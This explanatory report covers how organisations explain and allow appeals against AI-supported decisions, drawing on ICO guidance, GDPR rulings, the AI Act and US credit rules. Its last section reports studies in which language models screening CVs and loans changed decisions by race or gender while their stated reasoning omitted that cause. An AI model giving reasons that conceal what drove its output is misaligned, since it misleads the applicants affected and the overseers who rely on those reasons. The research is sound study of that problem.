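# Explaining and appealing AI-supported decisions about money, access, work and customers

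## What decision-support AI is, and what an affected person needs to be told

Decision-support AI is software that gives a score, flag or recommendation to the person who makes a decision. Lenders use it on loan applications, employers on job applicants, and public bodies on benefit claims. The software may be a short list of weighted factors or a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past cases. When a decision goes against someone, the employee who has to tell them often neither built nor chose the software, and the person's options depend largely on what that employee can explain.

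In an invented case, Ciara Doyle, a nurse, applies through a letting agency for a flat in Cork at €1,450 a month. The agency's software collects her letting history, ratings from earlier landlords and her payment records. One former landlord's ledger wrongly lists her rent for March and April 2024 as unpaid, because the landlord credited her transfers to another tenant. The software uses this data to calculate a score of 41 out of 100. The agency's cut-off is 55, so its employee, Mark, sees the score and the word "decline" on his screen. Doyle's bank statements, which show both transfers, are in the same file, but Mark has sixty applications to clear that afternoon and presses "confirm" without opening the statements. Doyle gets an email saying she did not meet the agency's criteria. When she rings, the woman who answers can see only that the application failed a check, and does not know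 how anyone would appeal.

The email was accurate, but Doyle couldn't act on it. She needed to know the evidence behind the refusal, how uncertain the score was, who had the authority to change the decision, and how to appeal.

### The evidence in one person's case

In its privacy notice, the agency might tell applicants that it uses automated tools to assess rental history. This describes the system and is the same for every applicant. To explain Doyle's refusal, the agency would tell her that she scored 41 against a cut-off of 55, that two months of apparent arrears counted against her, and which landlord supplied the record. She could then send her bank statements the same evening and ask the agency to correct the entry.

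Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes the same distinction in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), people need information about the actual outcome, which an organisation does not provide by repeating its privacy notice. For a loan, the ICO suggests, this could include the data the lender used, the period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The ICO also wants organisations to disclose whether third-party data influenced the result. That is the most useful fact in Doyle's case, because the mistake is in another organisation's records.

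How much staff can explain beyond listing the data depends on the model. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, Douglas (2025), an ethicist at Monash University, contrasts decision trees with more complex models. A decision tree is a chain of simple tests on factors such as income and employment, so staff can trace the path from application to result. With more complex models, engineers rely instead on methods such as Shapley values and LIME, which estimate afterwards how the model reached its output. Douglas stresses that these estimates are approximate and become less reliable as models grow more complex. He concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only where people can interpret the model itself.

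That seems too strong for a case like Doyle's. She does not need to know how the model works to show that the ledger is wrong, and the agency can correct the record, rerun the score and see whether the result changes. Douglas's point is stronger when every record is right and the applicant wants to know why those records counted against her. In that case, a confident list of "main reasons" could mislead, and staff should call it an estimate.

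### How often such a score is wrong

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply to the agency in a year and that 50 of them would fall behind on the rent. The software flags 40 of those 50, but also 95 of the 950 who would have paid. Those 95 are false positives, people it wrongly marks as a risk. The 10 it lets through who then fall behind are false negatives. The software is right about 895 of the 1,000 applicants, so it is almost 90 per cent accurate. But 95 of the 135 people it flags, about seven in ten, would have paid. Doyle needs to know this second figure because she was flagged.

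(The terms depend on what a system looks for. In a tool that searches for people entitled to a benefit, the false negative is the person who goes without. Staff do better to describe the mistake than to use its name.)

The two errors are not equally easy to detect. The agency's accounts show when a tenant stops paying, but the agency has no payment record for an applicant it refused. Appeals are one of the few ways it could learn that she would have paid.

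An error rate for the whole group doesn't show what could have gone wrong in one person's file. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives out-of-date data as one example. Another risk is that a pattern found in much of the population may not hold for the individual. The ICO's view is that predictions about people will always carry a margin of error. An employee who can tell Doyle both the error rate and the likely weak points gives her a reason to send evidence the software never had, such as a reference from her current landlord.

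### Who could have decided otherwise, and how to reach them

Mark had the bank statements within reach but followed the score. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence should have led the person to reject it. Agreement alone does not prove automation bias, since "confirm" might have been the correct button if the ledger had been right. If a reviewer agrees with the software 98 per cent of the time, the software may be very good or the reviewer may have stopped checking, and a supervisor cannot tell which from the percentage alone.

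A reviewer's working conditions matter as much as their attentiveness. Human authority is useful to Doyle only if a named person has the power, the information and the time to reach a different result. Mark had the power and the information, but not the time. Fear of blame can have the same effect as a full queue. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the ICO's argument that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If the agency tells Doyle who decided and what that person looked at, she can judge whether to send more evidence or ask for another reviewer.

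The ICO calls Mark's click, which came before the refusal took effect, human involvement. It calls any review that Doyle obtains afterwards human intervention. The difference matters legally. The law firm Shoosmiths, advising the body that represents London's boroughs, makes the same distinction in *Humans in the Lead* (2026). It says that human review helps to determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and that data protection law also requires such review.

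Reviewing a decision afterwards does not make up for a lack of human involvement before it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, with no person looking at a case unless the customer challenges it. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement, however good the later review is. Spot checks cannot serve as either the earlier involvement or the later review, because unselected cases get no human involvement and the affected person cannot ask for a spot check.

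The refusal itself should explain how to appeal. Doyle needs to know where to write, what she may add, who will review the decision and by when. The ICO allows organisations up to one month to act on a challenge in ordinary cases. That may be soon enough for a loan, but by then somebody else will be living in the flat, so the agency also needs to tell her whether it will hold the flat during the review.

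### What each member of staff must know

People in three positions do this work, and each needs different knowledge. The front-line employee answers Doyle's call. A reviewer either checks a recommendation before it takes effect, as Mark should have done, or hears the appeal. Someone more senior must be able to stop the system.

| Role | Must know | Need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line employee | What the organisation decided, the main evidence, that the score can be wrong and in what ways, who decided, how to lodge an appeal | How the model calculates the score |
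| Reviewer | The original records, the cut-off, the system's usual errors, whatever the person has added, the limits of the reviewer's own power to override | How to build or retrain the model |
| Person who can stop the system | How often appeals succeed, whether the same fault recurs, how many people it touches, how the work continues with the software off | The details of every file |

The front-line employee should not have to make up a defence of the score. Saying "I can't see why this record counted so heavily, and I am passing it to someone who can" helps Doyle more than a guess would. For this to work, there must be such a person, and the employee must know their name.

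The ICO expects reviewers to have access to all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. A reviewer who sees only the score and the word "decline" has little basis for disagreeing. The ICO also expects reviewers to weigh anything new that the person sends and to be trained in the system's limitations, including its potential for bias. It wants a record of how they carried out the review.

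The third position exists because a reviewer can correct only one file at a time. If the former landlord's ledger mixed up thirty tenants, Doyle's successful appeal does not correct the records of the other twenty-nine, most of whom will not appeal. The ICO advises organisations to monitor the outcomes of reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. Someone then has to act on those figures, and needs the authority to switch off a tool that colleagues rely on.

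### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability or finances.

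GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* sets out three exceptions to the rule. An organisation may decide by machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's rights. Society for Computers & Law's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems* lists the usual safeguards as the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It also cites guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's regulators, that the reviewer must have the "authority and capability to change the decision".

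This text may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that originally covered Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments sit, appeared to drop the changes to that article. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. Parliament must still adopt its own position before negotiations can start, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, so Article 22 stands for now. Britain has rewritten its own version of the article, and the ICO's draft guidance interprets the British wording, under which a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Doyle's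 agency is in Ireland, so the ICO does not bind it, but the tests in the guidance are a practical starting point for the same question under the EU text.

The ICO lists access to housing among the things that can make a decision significant, so her refusal could qualify. The software also evaluated her, rather than just applying a rule that a person had fixed in advance, as a payment system does when it rejects a type of card the shop does not take. Whether her refusal is covered therefore depends on whether the decision was "solely" automated. The agency will answer that its software is decision support and that Mark pressed the button.

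Calling a system "decision support" does not establish that a person made the decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The successful candidate's case had meaningful human involvement, but the rejected candidate's may have had none. The test is whether the person assessed the individual case while there was still time to change the outcome, and had the relevant data, the training to understand the output and the authority to alter it. In the ICO's contrasting example, a manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data, which the system has flagged, and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness. By these tests, Mark had the authority but never used it, and the agency probably made a solely automated decision.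 Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many British employers described their recruitment tools as decision support when the ICO's evidence suggested otherwise. The EU's Court of Justice has applied Article 22, on solely automated decisions, to credit scoring.

If Mark had opened the bank statements, misread them and refused Doyle anyway, the decision would have had real human involvement, and Article 22 would have given her no right to a review. She would have had to rely on other laws or on whatever appeal the agency chose to offer. By contrast, the right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Douglas quotes, concerns "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", wording that can cover AI-supported decisions as well as automated ones. The practical course for an organisation is to offer the same explanation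 and appeal for both kinds of decision. Otherwise, before answering a complaint, its staff must work out whether a colleague really paid attention to the case.

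## Credit refusals in Europe and the United States: stating the reasons for a score

A bank that refuses a loan has often bought the score from another company. The bank's employee can see the score and the cut-off but not the calculation, and the scoring company never meets the applicant. In Germany, one such company is SCHUFA, a private credit agency. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will repay or default much as the rest of the group did. An applicant who wants to know why her score was low can ask the bank or the agency, but each can refer her to the other.

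### SCHUFA: a score that amounts to a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the courts call OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data and erase some entries that she said were wrong. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in her case, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

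The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA itself had made a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR by calculating the score. The article applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The CJEU found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. For the third condition, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer with an insufficient score "in almost all cases". A credit agency therefore makes an automated decision when it produces a score and another company "draws strongly" on it in granting, running or ending a contract.

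The judges wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information.

The ruling also meant that SCHUFA needed a legal basis for producing scores at all, because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions of this kind unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied one, since the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

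The ruling also left open how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about what banks do. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and as evidence at another. If one bank refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers, while staff at another review the files and lend to 30 of every 100, only the first looks like the bank in the ruling. Under this ruling, a high rate of agreement between the score and the lender's decisions may be enough to bring the score within Article 22. A lender that calls a bought-in score "one factor among several" should be able to show how often its staff depart from it.

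### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

In the next case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency's only explanation of its method to CK was that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

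CK then tried to enforce the judgment, but Vienna's city council, the enforcing authority, refused. It found that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since losing the case. The information the agency gave her showed very good credit, yet the assessment that went to the operator had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

A second court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency was also to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

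The CJEU set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). CK had a "genuine right to an explanation", so the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. It must do so even if the calculation is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that, for a profile like this one, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

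An explanation along these lines, with invented details, might read: "We used your age, your address and your payment record. You have no missed payments. You lost the most points because you moved four months ago. You would have passed if you had lived at the same address for two years." CK could understand this without any mathematics, and if she had actually lived there for six years, she would know which detail to dispute.

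The words "actually applied" matter because the two results contradicted each other. The CJEU held that, if the Vienna court confirms the mismatch, CK can obtain the profile that went to the operator, and the agency must explain why that profile differed from the one it had shown her. Staff who explain a refusal therefore need the score the lender used, with its date and version, because a score recalculated for the customer's enquiry may differ.

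### Secrecy, and SCHUFA's new score

Both agencies had relied on trade secrecy. In CK's case, Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled out this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

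This makes "I can't tell you, it's a trade secret" an incomplete answer, because the company has to be willing to show the secret to someone else. Front-line employees need the name of a colleague who can make that disclosure, and should still tell the customer everything that is not in dispute. The procedure is slow, though. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court first found in CK's favour, and few people will pursue a case over a €10 phone contract for that long.

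SCHUFA has since redesigned its score. The new version, which it scheduled for launch in March 2026, uses twelve criteria to produce a total between 100 and 999 points. The criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank contract, recent credit enquiries and payment defaults. SCHUFA promised to show people their points for each criterion, and to show consumers and companies the same score. These changes would avoid the confusion in CK's case and give applicants much of what SCHUFA had refused to tell OQ. They would not fully explain a bank's refusal, because a bank may add its own data and choose its own cut-off.

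### Article 86 of the AI Act, and when it applies

If a bank employee weighs the score against the applicant's payslips before refusing the loan, the right that CK won does not clearly apply, but Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, can cover such a refusal.

The right belongs to anyone affected by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects who considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They ask the "deployer", the organisation that used the system, so a loan applicant would ask the bank. The bank must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those used to detect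 financial fraud.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, according to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the federation of Europe's national consumer organisations. If the GDPR entitles an applicant to an explanation, she relies on the GDPR instead of Article 86.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but it is harder to say whether anyone can use it yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the Act. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and nothing in Article 113 delays it.

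In practice, Article 86 is on hold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among the postponed sections. A bank can argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 covers nothing yet. An applicant can answer that Article 86 refers to the annex, which already lists credit scoring.

The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle for the applicant. For high-risk systems on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, 2 December 2027, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, "only if, as from that date, those systems are subject to significant changes" in design. Every credit-scoring system now in use went into service before that date, so on this wording no bank yet has to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Even after that date, a bank could keep such a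 system outside the Act by not significantly changing its design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, 2 August 2030.

An applicant who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 will probably lose, because the text of Article 111 makes no exception for that article. A court could still conclude that lawmakers never meant to postpone explanations. The European Union justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and a bank needs neither to explain a refusal. The recital on existing systems is mostly about manufacturers, who may keep selling an unchanged model without new certification.

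### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and the applicant does not have to establish whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. It can include the reasons in that notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

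The lender must give an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal. Telling her that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Doyle's email from the letting agency would not meet this requirement if she had been applying for a loan. The official commentary to Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If the lender refused an applicant because of the age of her car, it must tell her so, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repayment.

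The American duty is weaker than the European one in another respect, because the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason on its own. The applicant learns which factor to look at, but not what the lender's file contains. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly makes up for this by requiring a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes. American applicants get a short list of reasons quickly, while CK had to go to court for the fuller account she was entitled to.

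Recent changes have left the core of the duty in place. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. In November 2025 it proposed revising the regulation, chiefly the rules on indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but did not propose changing the section on reasons. The Act itself also requires specific reasons, so the CFPB could not abolish the requirement by rewriting the regulation or withdrawing guidance.

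### Two ways to find the main reason

A scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. A lender that uses one must choose a comparison before it can identify the "principal reasons" for refusing credit.

Suppose a lender's pass mark is 92. An applicant gets 20 points for credit use (the share of her available credit she has already drawn), 30 for the length of her credit history and 10 for recent enquiries by other lenders, for a total of 60. More points are better on every factor, but the points alone do not show which factor lowered her score most. Her lowest figure is the 10 points for enquiries, but if hardly anyone gets more than 18 for that factor, she cannot have lost many points there.

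The lender therefore subtracts her points from an average. It might use the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants.

| | Credit use | Length of history | Recent enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| Her shortfall against them | **20** | 6 | 8 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 45 | 17 |
| Her shortfall against them | 12 | **15** | 7 |

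The order of the reasons for refusing the applicant depends on whom she is compared with, even though her file and the scorecard stay the same. If she is compared with applicants who just passed, credit use is the main reason and length of credit history comes last. If she is compared with all applicants, length of history comes first.

The Regulation B commentary permits both comparisons, as well as any other method that gives substantially similar results. A lender can therefore list either factor first and still comply.

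A lender could abuse that freedom by changing the comparison from one applicant to the next to keep an embarrassing factor off the list, so it should fix one method in advance and record it. Comparison with applicants who barely passed is usually better for someone who wants to reapply, because it shows what a successful application near the pass mark looks like. The average for all applicants includes many people with long histories and totals far above 92, whom she does not need to match.

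The notice can list all three factors, since the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The employee who takes her call should tell her whom she is being compared with as well as which factors counted against her: "You scored 60 and needed 92. Compared with people who only just passed, you lost the most points for using a lot of your available credit. Recent applications and a fairly short credit history also counted against you. Our file shows that you owe $4,600 on a card with a $5,000 limit. Is that right?"

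The last question matters most if the balance is wrong. The employee should not tell her that credit use was the only reason, or that she will get the loan once she has paid off the card. If her credit use points rose to 40, the average for applicants who narrowly passed, her total score would be 80 and the lender would refuse her again.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with a monthly income of €2,600 instead of €2,300, we would have accepted you". The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation when it proposed telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome. To produce one, software changes the applicant's data a little at a time and reruns the model until it finds the smallest change that leads to acceptance. This works even with models too complex for people to understand,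 because the software needs only their outputs.

On this scorecard, more than one set of changes could count as the "smallest". Suppose credit use can earn at most 50 points. Full marks there would bring the applicant to 90, two short of the pass mark, so improving credit use alone would not have been enough. Two more points for enquiries would take her to 92. She would also reach 92 with 40 for credit use, 34 for history and 18 for enquiries. Both answers are correct, but she might manage the first within months by paying off the card and making no new applications, while the second also requires a longer credit history, which she can get only by waiting.

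Someone has to decide how to weigh a lower card balance against another year of credit history, and the software will apply that decision. Staff should offer applicants more than one way to qualify where they can, and leave out changes that applicants cannot make. A 23-year-old cannot act on being told that she would have been approved at age 40, even if it is true.

A change that improves one part of the score can also lower another. An applicant who takes out a new loan to clear her card gains points for credit use but may lose some for recent enquiries. By the time she reapplies, the lender may have raised the pass mark or replaced the model. A counterfactual describes one past decision, so the employee should avoid wording that sounds like a promise of approval.

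A counterfactual carries a more serious risk when the file is wrong. If the lender recorded an income of €2,300 and her payslips show €2,700, a counterfactual would lead her to think she must earn more when she only needed to send the payslips. The CJEU distinguished improving one's chances from contesting an error, and based the right to check one's data on a separate part of the GDPR's rules on access. The employee should therefore read out the recorded income before suggesting that she needs a higher one.

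A counterfactual can also hide the factor an applicant would most want to challenge. If a model takes 15 points off for a postcode, an extra €300 of income might have been enough to pass. The lender could then truthfully cite the income without mentioning the postcode. The American method has an advantage here, because a lender that compares points factor by factor must list the postcode if it was a principal reason.

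### How much lenders should disclose

The consumer group BEUC argues that people who cannot see how a lender reached a decision cannot detect errors or discrimination, or judge whether a complaint is worth making. It wants explanations to go beyond a short list and cover the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs, and how these led to the outcome. It also wants organisations to provide explanations without being asked. If an organisation believes it owes no explanation, BEUC wants it to say why within a short deadline.

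The case for volunteering an explanation is strong. An applicant who does not know that software scored her has no reason to ask about it, and the lender already has the relevant data when it refuses her. A person who has to find out about a right before using it will often give up.

BEUC goes further and wants explanations under Article 86 to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight. A single refusal letter can't help much with that. An applicant might learn that nobody opened her payslips, but a model's unfair treatment of a group shows up only across many files, which she will never see. BEUC proposes that people first get an explanation and then complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, which is better placed to find such unfairness because it would have access to the wider data. However, the Future of Privacy Forum reported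 after the July changes that several countries had yet to appoint this authority.

Lenders and credit agencies reply that a full explanation would give away a product they paid to develop. The objection is reasonable for the complete formula, but the CJEU does not require them to give applicants that. Explanations of single cases reveal much less. A competitor that collected thousands of exact counterfactuals could start to reconstruct the model, so a lender has some reason to give ranges or limit automated requests, but that risk does not justify refusing to tell one applicant the balance on her own card.

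The other objection to disclosure is that applicants who know what earns points may game the score, changing it without becoming any more likely to repay. Someone could move a card balance to a shop's instalment plan that the credit agency does not record, which would lower her recorded credit use but not her debt. An applicant who pays the balance off has also responded to the score, but in the way the lender wanted. How much harm disclosure does depends on the factor. If a factor is easy to manipulate and has little to do with repayment, the lender's model is flawed, and keeping the factor secret does not fix it.

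American lenders have given reasons for refusals since the 1970s and still use scores, and SCHUFA has chosen to publish its criteria. Applicants may still game the scores, but these examples make it hard to defend giving no reasons. The argument for secrecy is stronger for fraud checks, where a fraudster could use a precise explanation to work out what to change. Even then, an honest applicant stopped by mistake needs a reviewer who can see the details and has the authority to overrule the check.

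## Language models that screen job applicants: when the stated reason is not the cause

A credit scorecard adds up points to reach a decision, so a lender that lists an applicant's biggest shortfalls is reporting what produced the refusal. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, has no such points to list. A recruiter can give it a CV and a job description and get back a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons, but those reasons may not be what caused the recommendation. The recruiter may be tempted to paste the paragraph into the rejection email anyway, because it reads well and refers to the applicant's real career.

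### Why the reason is another output

A language model generates text in small pieces, each about the length of a word. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and picks one, usually with some randomness. It produces both the "No" of a recommendation and the stated reason, "lacks recent commercial experience", in this way. It does not look up the calculation behind the "No" and copy it into the reason.

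If the model writes its recommendation before its reason, the reason cannot have caused the recommendation. Many users ask for the reasoning first, which researchers call chain of thought. The reasoning can then affect the recommendation, because the model uses it as input. But the applicant's name is also in the input, and it can lead the model to emphasize strengths or weaknesses in its reasoning. The recommendation then follows from reasoning that never mentions the name.

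Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what caused the output. A reason can be true and still unfaithful. For example, an applicant may lack commercial experience, as the model says, yet the model might have recommended an interview for the same CV under another name. Detecting this requires running the model again with part of the input changed, such as the name, because the stated reason alone is not enough to tell.

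### The same CV under different names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this comparison on 120 real information technology CVs, minus nine very long ones. They gave each CV names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, and kept the career history the same. They asked eight models whether to interview the candidate: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4, and four models that anyone can download. Every request included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

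When given little more than the CV, the models treated the versions almost alike. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its locations and the description of its culture from Meta's careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points more often each commercial model recommended the Black version of a CV than the White one, averaged over the four instructions.

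| Setting | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request, yes or no | 1 | 0 | 1 (version 4) |
| Meta's details, yes or no | 7 | 8 | 9 (version 4) |
| Meta's details, reasoning first | 4 | 0 | 2 (version 3.5) |
| Meta's details, reasoning first, top 10 per cent only | 5 | 7 | 8 (version 3.5) |

Asking for reasoning narrowed the gap, but requiring selectivity widened it again. In the most selective setting, under the one instruction of the four that expressly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups, Claude Sonnet 3.5 recommended 64 per cent of the Black versions and 52 per cent of the White ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

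Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for keywords and also had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender in any setting with a significant gap. They then looked at Claude Sonnet 4, using its longer, built-in reasoning, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name reversed the recommendation for 63 CVs, and there was no acknowledgement of this anywhere in the reasoning.

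One of those CVs described about twenty years of IT work, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. It got a yes under the name Tamika Williams, with reasoning that noted the government background but treated the skills as transferable, and a no under the name Todd Baker, with the same background as a main objection. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would be satisfied with it.

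A single flipped pair could be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same CV, so the gap across the whole set is stronger evidence. When Karvonen and Marks adjusted the internal signals that correlate with race and gender in the four downloadable models, the gaps shrank to below 2.5 points. An employer that rents a commercial model usually has no access to those signals. Deleting names doesn't fully solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one, the gap still averaged up to 7.6 points, although the colleges may also differ in prestige.

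The experiment covered one occupation and did not include detailed job descriptions, so these figures do not predict the gap in another employer's tool. The direction of the gap can also differ between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

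An average also hides the people who were disadvantaged in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443.

### A wider search in 2026

The models in Gao and colleagues' test answered with one word, so the test could not show whether their reasons would have mentioned the name. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested both decisions and reasons, using seven models and 1,336 inputs from Karvonen and Marks's CV data. They had one language model suggest signals that might sway a decision, rather than choosing the signals in advance. Software then produced two versions of each CV, one with the signal and one without. The model under test gave its reasoning and a decision for each version.

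Arcuschin and colleagues listed a signal only if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and was cited as a factor in the reasoning for at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision flipped. By these criteria, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points. QwQ-32B's recommendation rate was also 4 points higher when the CV mentioned Spanish, which the job did not require.

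That 30 per cent limit excluded many signals because the models did cite them, so the list is weak evidence of how often stated reasons omit a cause. One race-related signal appeared in 67.5 per cent of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses but in only 6 per cent of GPT-4.1's. About a third of the listed effects also had confidence intervals that included zero, so the repeated pattern across models is better evidence than any single figure.

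The same study included loan applications, and one shows that a model can cite a real fact that did not cause its decision. A janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, citing an implausible income for a janitor and possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan and cited the same figure as a strong income. A loan officer could reasonably ask any janitor for proof of that income, but the model treated it as suspicious only when the application described the janitor as Caucasian.

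### When researchers control the cause

Hiring decisions often have no single correct answer to check against, so researchers also test faithfulness on questions where they control the cause. They add a hint to a question, see whether the model's answer changes to match it, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), those models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

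Other results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites one test in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. In another test it cites, on 445 logic puzzles, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful hints less than 2 per cent.

In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained a small model to decide loans by a single attribute, for example by approving every Canadian. The model learned to do so, but its reasoning rarely gave nationality as a factor. An advantage of this experiment is that the researchers knew what caused the decisions, because they had trained the model to decide that way. They call the work incomplete.

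If a tool's stated reasons mention an applicant's age, someone should investigate. But these results mean that reasons that don't mention age are only weak evidence that it had no effect, so an employer that searches them for forbidden words and finds none has not shown that the tool is fair.

### Stated confidence

Some users also ask the model for a confidence percentage. This figure is generated text, like the rest of the answer, but researchers can compare it with how often the model is right. One measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.33 if it always gives 90 per cent confidence and 0.24 if it always gives 60 per cent.

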